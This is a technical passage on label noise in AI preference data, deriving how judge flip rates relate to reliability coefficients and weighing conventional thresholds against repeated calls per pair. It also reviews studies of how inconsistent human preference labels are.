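The flipping experiments measure the effect of adding errors to labels that already contained some. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the HH labels were already wrong, while Im and Li cite an estimate of 25–30%. If the true figure is 25%, flipping 40% of the labels at random makes 45% of them wrong, because some flips correct existing errors. Even with 0% added flips, the labels contain the original errors, so the experiments don't show how much a policy would gain from removing them.

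Real mistakes are also more common on some pairs than on others. Nishimori and colleagues note that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar answers than clearly different ones, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uniform flipping reverses obvious preferences as often as close ones, which few competent judges would do, so in this respect injected flips may harm training more than a judge's errors. But a judge with no strong preference is also the most likely to be swayed by position or length, so its errors on close pairs may follow those features.

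Wu compared the two cases by reversing either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. This is surprising because the logistic loss produces the largest gradients for labels that strongly contradict the model, which should make reversed clear pairs more harmful. The experiment also isn't a realistic test of a weak judge, because a judge that guesses on close pairs gets about half of them right, while Wu reversed them all.

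Im and Li simulated more realistic errors by making a wrong label more likely when the two answers' true rewards were similar. Accuracy declined in much the same way as with uniform flips. But only the reward gap affected the chance of error, so the mistakes had no separate link to length or position.

A developer with gold labels can check for such links by comparing the judge's errors with features of the answers. If the judge makes 200 errors and chooses the longer answer in 150 of them, those errors are much more dangerous than 200 errors split evenly between longer and shorter answers, even though the error rate is the same.

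## Which reliability threshold preference data should meet

A policy can learn from labels with many random errors, so a developer has to decide how much reliability is worth paying for. The commonly used thresholds come from psychological testing, content analysis and medicine, where people use data differently.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

The best-known threshold is .70, which researchers usually credit to Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook on psychological measurement. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked the original passage for *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* and found that Nunnally accepted .70 only in the early stages of research, to save time and effort. He recommended .80 for basic research, and at least .90 and preferably .95 when an important decision depends on one person's score. The typical error in a score is √(1 − r) standard deviations,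 where r is the reliability. At .90, that is almost a third of a standard deviation, or nearly five points on an IQ test.

Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in eleven journals that cited Nunnally for the .70 rule, and only four of them were about early research or new scales. Researchers use a separate .70 rule to decide whether a group's ratings agree closely enough to be averaged. Lance and colleagues traced it to a telephone call in 1987 and a 1988 book chapter that used the figure without explicitly recommending it.

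Content analysts, who sort texts such as news reports into categories, use reliability thresholds of .667 and .80. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the alpha coefficient, advises researchers to reject data with an alpha below .667, accept .80 in most cases, and be stricter if the results could endanger someone's life. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the .80 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 book that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" at lower reliabilities. That reason matters to a researcher who wants to publish a correlation, but machine learning uses the labels to train a model.

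For intraclass correlations, medical researchers often cite Koo and Li's *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016). *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives its bands as poor below .5, moderate up to .75, good up to .9 and excellent above that. According to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, the bands apply only with at least 30 varied objects and three raters. The same paper lists another scheme that calls .75 excellent. Eight answers from one policy to one prompt are too few and too similar for either scheme.

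All these conventions concern either decisions about people or codings that researchers publish. Developers usually train on thousands of preference labels together, so an error in any one label matters much less.

### Flip rates and coefficients on one scale

Suppose a judge's majority verdict m is +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half, and each call departs from it with the same probability e. The average verdict on a pair is then

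(1 − e)·m + e·(−m) = (1 − 2e)·m

Across pairs, these averages have a variance of (1 − 2e)². Single verdicts are +1 and −1 equally often, so their total variance is 1. The reliability of one call is therefore

r = (1 − 2e)²

Flip rates of 10% and 20% give reliabilities of .64 and .36. Reaching .80 requires a flip rate of about 5%.

Kappa is on the same scale as the reliability r. Two calls with error rate e agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), which equals (1 + r)/2. Chance agreement is one-half when labels are balanced, so kappa is 2·(1 + r)/2 − 1 = r. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise treats kappa as a generalizability coefficient for raters who give categorical verdicts.

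Chen and colleagues screened rewards by their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the same two variances, so the reliability of one call is r = SNR²/(SNR² + 1). An SNR of 1 therefore gives a reliability of .50.

The gate in *RAR²* requires a reliability of only 1/6 per call. At that value, the Spearman-Brown formula for five calls, 5r/(1 + 4r), gives a reliability of one-half for the five calls combined. With K calls, the requirement is 1/(K + 1) per call, so it falls as K rises.

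| Reference point | Reliability of one call | Flip rate | Two calls agree | SNR | Calls needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunnally, decisions about people | .90 | 2.6% | 95% | 3.0 | 1 |
| Nunnally, basic research; Krippendorff, most uses | .80 | 5.3% | 90% | 2.0 | 1 |
| Nunnally, early research | .70 | 8.2% | 85% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Krippendorff, minimum | .667 | 9.2% | 83% | 1.4 | 2 |
| One flip in ten | .64 | 10% | 82% | 1.3 | 3 |
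| Signal equal to noise | .50 | 14.6% | 75% | 1.0 | 4 |
| One flip in five | .36 | 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 8 |
| *RAR²* gate, five calls | .17 | 29.6% | 58% | 0.45 | 20 |

Converting flip rate to reliability underestimates reliability when a few pairs cause most of the flips. The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* had an average flip rate of 13.6%, which would mean a reliability of .53 if every question were equally unstable. But two calls on the same question disagreed only about 18% of the time, which implies a reliability of about .64 for balanced labels.

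### More pairs or more calls per pair

Random noise weakens the correlation between a label and any feature of the answers. Lance and colleagues give the standard formula, in which the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of each variable's reliability. If a feature, such as whether an answer cites a source, is measured without error, the true correlation is multiplied only by √r, where r is the label's reliability.

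The number of pairs needed to detect a weak correlation is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so N pairs with reliability r are about as informative as N·r pairs with noise-free labels. Since r = (1 − 2e)², this agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for flipped labels.

Now suppose a developer can afford n calls and makes k of them on each pair. That gives n/k pairs, and each averaged label has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Multiplying the two gives

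information = n·r / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Only the denominator depends on k, so each repeated call reduces the total. With 1,000 calls and r = .36, the results are:

| Calls per pair | Pairs | Reliability of averaged label | Equivalent noise-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | .36 | 360 |
| 2 | 500 | .53 | 265 |
| 5 | 200 | .74 | 148 |
| 10 | 100 | .85 | 85 |

A developer who insisted on .80 would reject the most informative of these datasets and accept the least informative.

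The calculation assumes that random errors average out in training, and a simulation by Reidsma and Carletta supports this. They generated 3,000 items, each with a feature and one correct label out of five possible ones, then added mistakes to the labels to imitate human annotators. A neural network trained on 2,000 of the items learned to ignore random mistakes even when kappa was very low. On the other 1,000, it matched the correct labels more often than it matched the simulated annotators' labels, because some of its apparent errors were mistakes in those labels.

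The simulation used a simple classifier and didn't compare labeling the same items repeatedly with labeling new ones. The advantage of new pairs could be smaller for a policy that memorizes individual wrong labels, as can happen in DPO.

### Where higher reliability is worth the cost

Repeated calls become worthwhile when pairs are expensive, for instance because each answer is a long research report. If obtaining a pair costs as much as c judge calls, the information per unit of cost is highest at about

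k = √( c(1 − r)/r )

With r = .36 and c = 5, about three calls per pair is best. A budget worth 1,000 calls would buy 167 pairs with one call each, equivalent to 60 noise-free pairs. With three calls each, it would buy 125 pairs, equivalent to 79 noise-free pairs. If the developer has only 200 pairs and can't get more, going from one call per pair to five makes them equivalent to 148 noise-free pairs instead of 72.

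Systematic errors are another reason to want high agreement, especially across wordings and judges. At a reliability of .80, two judges disagree on 10% of balanced pairs, compared with 32% at .36. When agreement is higher, a bias that only one judge has can therefore change fewer labels.

But even a kappa of .80 can be too low. In a second simulation, Reidsma and Carletta had the annotators overuse the rarest label. The network learned this pattern, and because the test labels contained it too, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. This happened only at kappas below about .55 when the feature predicted the correct label very well, but it could happen even above .80 when the feature was a poor predictor.

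To find such patterns, they suggest testing whether two annotators' labels are associated on only the items where the two disagree. This test doesn't work for preference labels with two possible verdicts, because annotators who disagree always give opposite verdicts. A developer can instead check whether one judge chose the longer answer, or the answer shown first, in most of the disagreements.

Safety labels need more care because unsafe replies are usually rare. Suppose a judge's majority verdict is "unsafe" for 500 of 10,000 replies, and each call gives the opposite of the majority verdict 5% of the time. One call per reply marks 475 of the unsafe replies as unsafe, but also 475 of the safe ones, so half of the "unsafe" labels are wrong. The reliability is .45, compared with .81 for balanced labels at the same error rate.

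Making two more calls on each of the 950 flagged replies and taking a majority vote would reduce the false warnings to about 46 and lose about one correct warning. This would take 1,900 extra calls, compared with 20,000 to recheck everything. It would not recover the 25 unsafe replies that the first call missed. If missing unsafe replies is a greater danger than false warnings, the developer has to recheck the replies marked safe as well.

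Evaluation sets also justify a stricter standard, because random errors in the test labels make models look more alike. If the errors are systematic and one model tends to make the same ones, the worse model can score higher.

Test sets are usually small enough for repeated calls to be affordable. For a judge with a 20% flip rate, the majority of nine calls differs from the judge's long-run majority only about 2% of the time. Nine calls per pair on 500 pairs is 4,500 calls. Repeated calls don't remove the judge's systematic biases, so they don't replace gold labels.

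### How reliable human preference labels are

Human preference labels often fall short of the conventional thresholds too. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset with the choices of eight high-scoring reward models. On 26% of pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human label. The share was 21% for helpfulness pairs and 39% for harmlessness pairs.

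Three new annotators then judged 160 of the pairs. They could choose either answer, or call both good or both bad. Fleiss's kappa, which extends the coefficient to more than two raters, ranged from fair (above .2) to moderate (above .4) across groups of pairs. With two equally common labels, kappas of .2 and .4 would mean that two people agree on 60% and 70% of pairs. This is poor agreement by content-analysis standards, though the extra options make the comparison with ordinary preference labels inexact.

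The low agreement came mostly from differences in judgement, not carelessness. In the groups with the lowest agreement, Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of cases to different thresholds for what counts as good, 29% to different criteria, 28% to highly subjective questions and only 2% to labelling mistakes. A better rubric might reduce the differences in thresholds and criteria, but asking the same people again wouldn't.

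Mistakes were much more common among labels that contradicted all eight reward models. When the new annotators also rejected the original label, 64% of cases were clear mislabelling. Yeh and colleagues then developed an automatic cleaning method for the problems they had found. In 77% of comparisons, GPT-4 rated a Llama-3-8B model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data. Ties count as successes, so two identical models would score above 50%. The result still suggests that removing particular errors can help even when people disagree about many of the remaining pairs.

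These kappas measure agreement between people, so they are not comparable with the reliability of repeated calls to one judge. Repeated calls are more like one person rating the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a prompt was. Both datasets use ratings out of 100.

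In PRISM, 20% of 683 repeated ratings of nearly identical content differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 29% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, though this test used only three pairs of prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

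Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers don't reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. A person who picks answer A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, which is reasonable to train on, while a person who rates a greeting at random has none. A reliability coefficient can't distinguish no preference from a very weak one, because both produce inconsistent answers.

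They classified 44 cases in which a person had given very different ratings to identical content. In 57% of the cases they found no basis for a preference, and in 32% they concluded that the person had constructed one on the spot. The classification relies partly on the content, so it is an interpretation, not a direct measurement of what people thought.

Discarding the least consistent annotators can change whose views the data represent. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

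Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the ratings towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100, the top of the scale, has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strict annotators. The same problem could arise with AI judges, since one that calls almost everything unsafe will also be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

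The labels may be usable as they are, since developers have trained useful models on human preferences despite the low agreement, and a model of annotator noise can give inconsistent people less weight. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such a model still treats a missing preference as a noisy measurement of a real one. AI feedback has a similar problem, because when people have no preference between two answers, a judge with a reliability near 1 still produces a firm label, and the policy learns a preference that people don't have.

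Unreliable human labels also limit how well a judge can appear to perform. If single human labels differ from the human majority 20% of the time, a judge that always matched the majority would agree with only 80% of them. A developer needs several human labels per pair to tell whether a judge matches the majority more than 80% of the time.

### One number, one per facet or a pilot run

A single threshold for all preference data would be easy to report and would help catch judges whose verdicts are almost random. But it would ignore the number of pairs, the share of rare labels and how the data will be used. Both the 1,000 single labels with a reliability of .36 and the safety labels with a reliability of .45 would fail a threshold of .70, although only the first set is likely to be good enough as it stands. The .7 rule that Choi and colleagues apply to judges has the same limitation.

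Separate thresholds for each facet make more sense, because the remedies differ. With a large training set, a developer can accept a lot of sampling noise, remove the order effect by judging each pair in both orders, and require more agreement across wordings and judges. That agreement matters most if one wording and one judge will produce all the labels.

A label can meet the reliability threshold for each source of error separately and still be unreliable overall. Suppose the signal variance is 1, and runs, wordings and judges each add an error variance of .25. The coefficient is 1/1.25 = .80 with any one source included, but 1/1.75 = .57 with all three. The developer should therefore also calculate the coefficient with all the error sources included.

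A pilot training run tests how well the labels work for training. Reidsma and Carletta recommend a similar test for complicated cases, a simulation with the kind and amount of disagreement that the developer suspects in the data. With preference labels, a developer could spend the same budget in two or three ways, such as labeling many pairs with one call each or fewer pairs with three calls each, then train a small policy on each dataset and have people compare the answers. Pilot runs are useful because the strictest cutoff can seem safest and still do worse than no gate, as it did in the experiments with *RAR²*.

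Pilots are expensive and their results are noisy. Measuring a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, and two training runs on the same data can produce different policies. A design that suits a small policy may not suit a larger one, whose answers might be harder for the judge to tell apart. If the same judge supplies the labels and grades the pilot, a policy that has learned the judge's biases will look like a success.

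The cheapest way to limit these costs is to run a small crossed study of the judge first. The variance components it estimates and the price of a pair can rule out wasteful designs before any training, leaving only two or three to pilot. A fixed minimum reliability is still reasonable for safety filters and evaluation sets, where individual labels matter. That minimum is better stated as an error rate, such as the share of unsafe replies the judge may miss, because the same reliability coefficient can correspond to very different numbers of missed replies.
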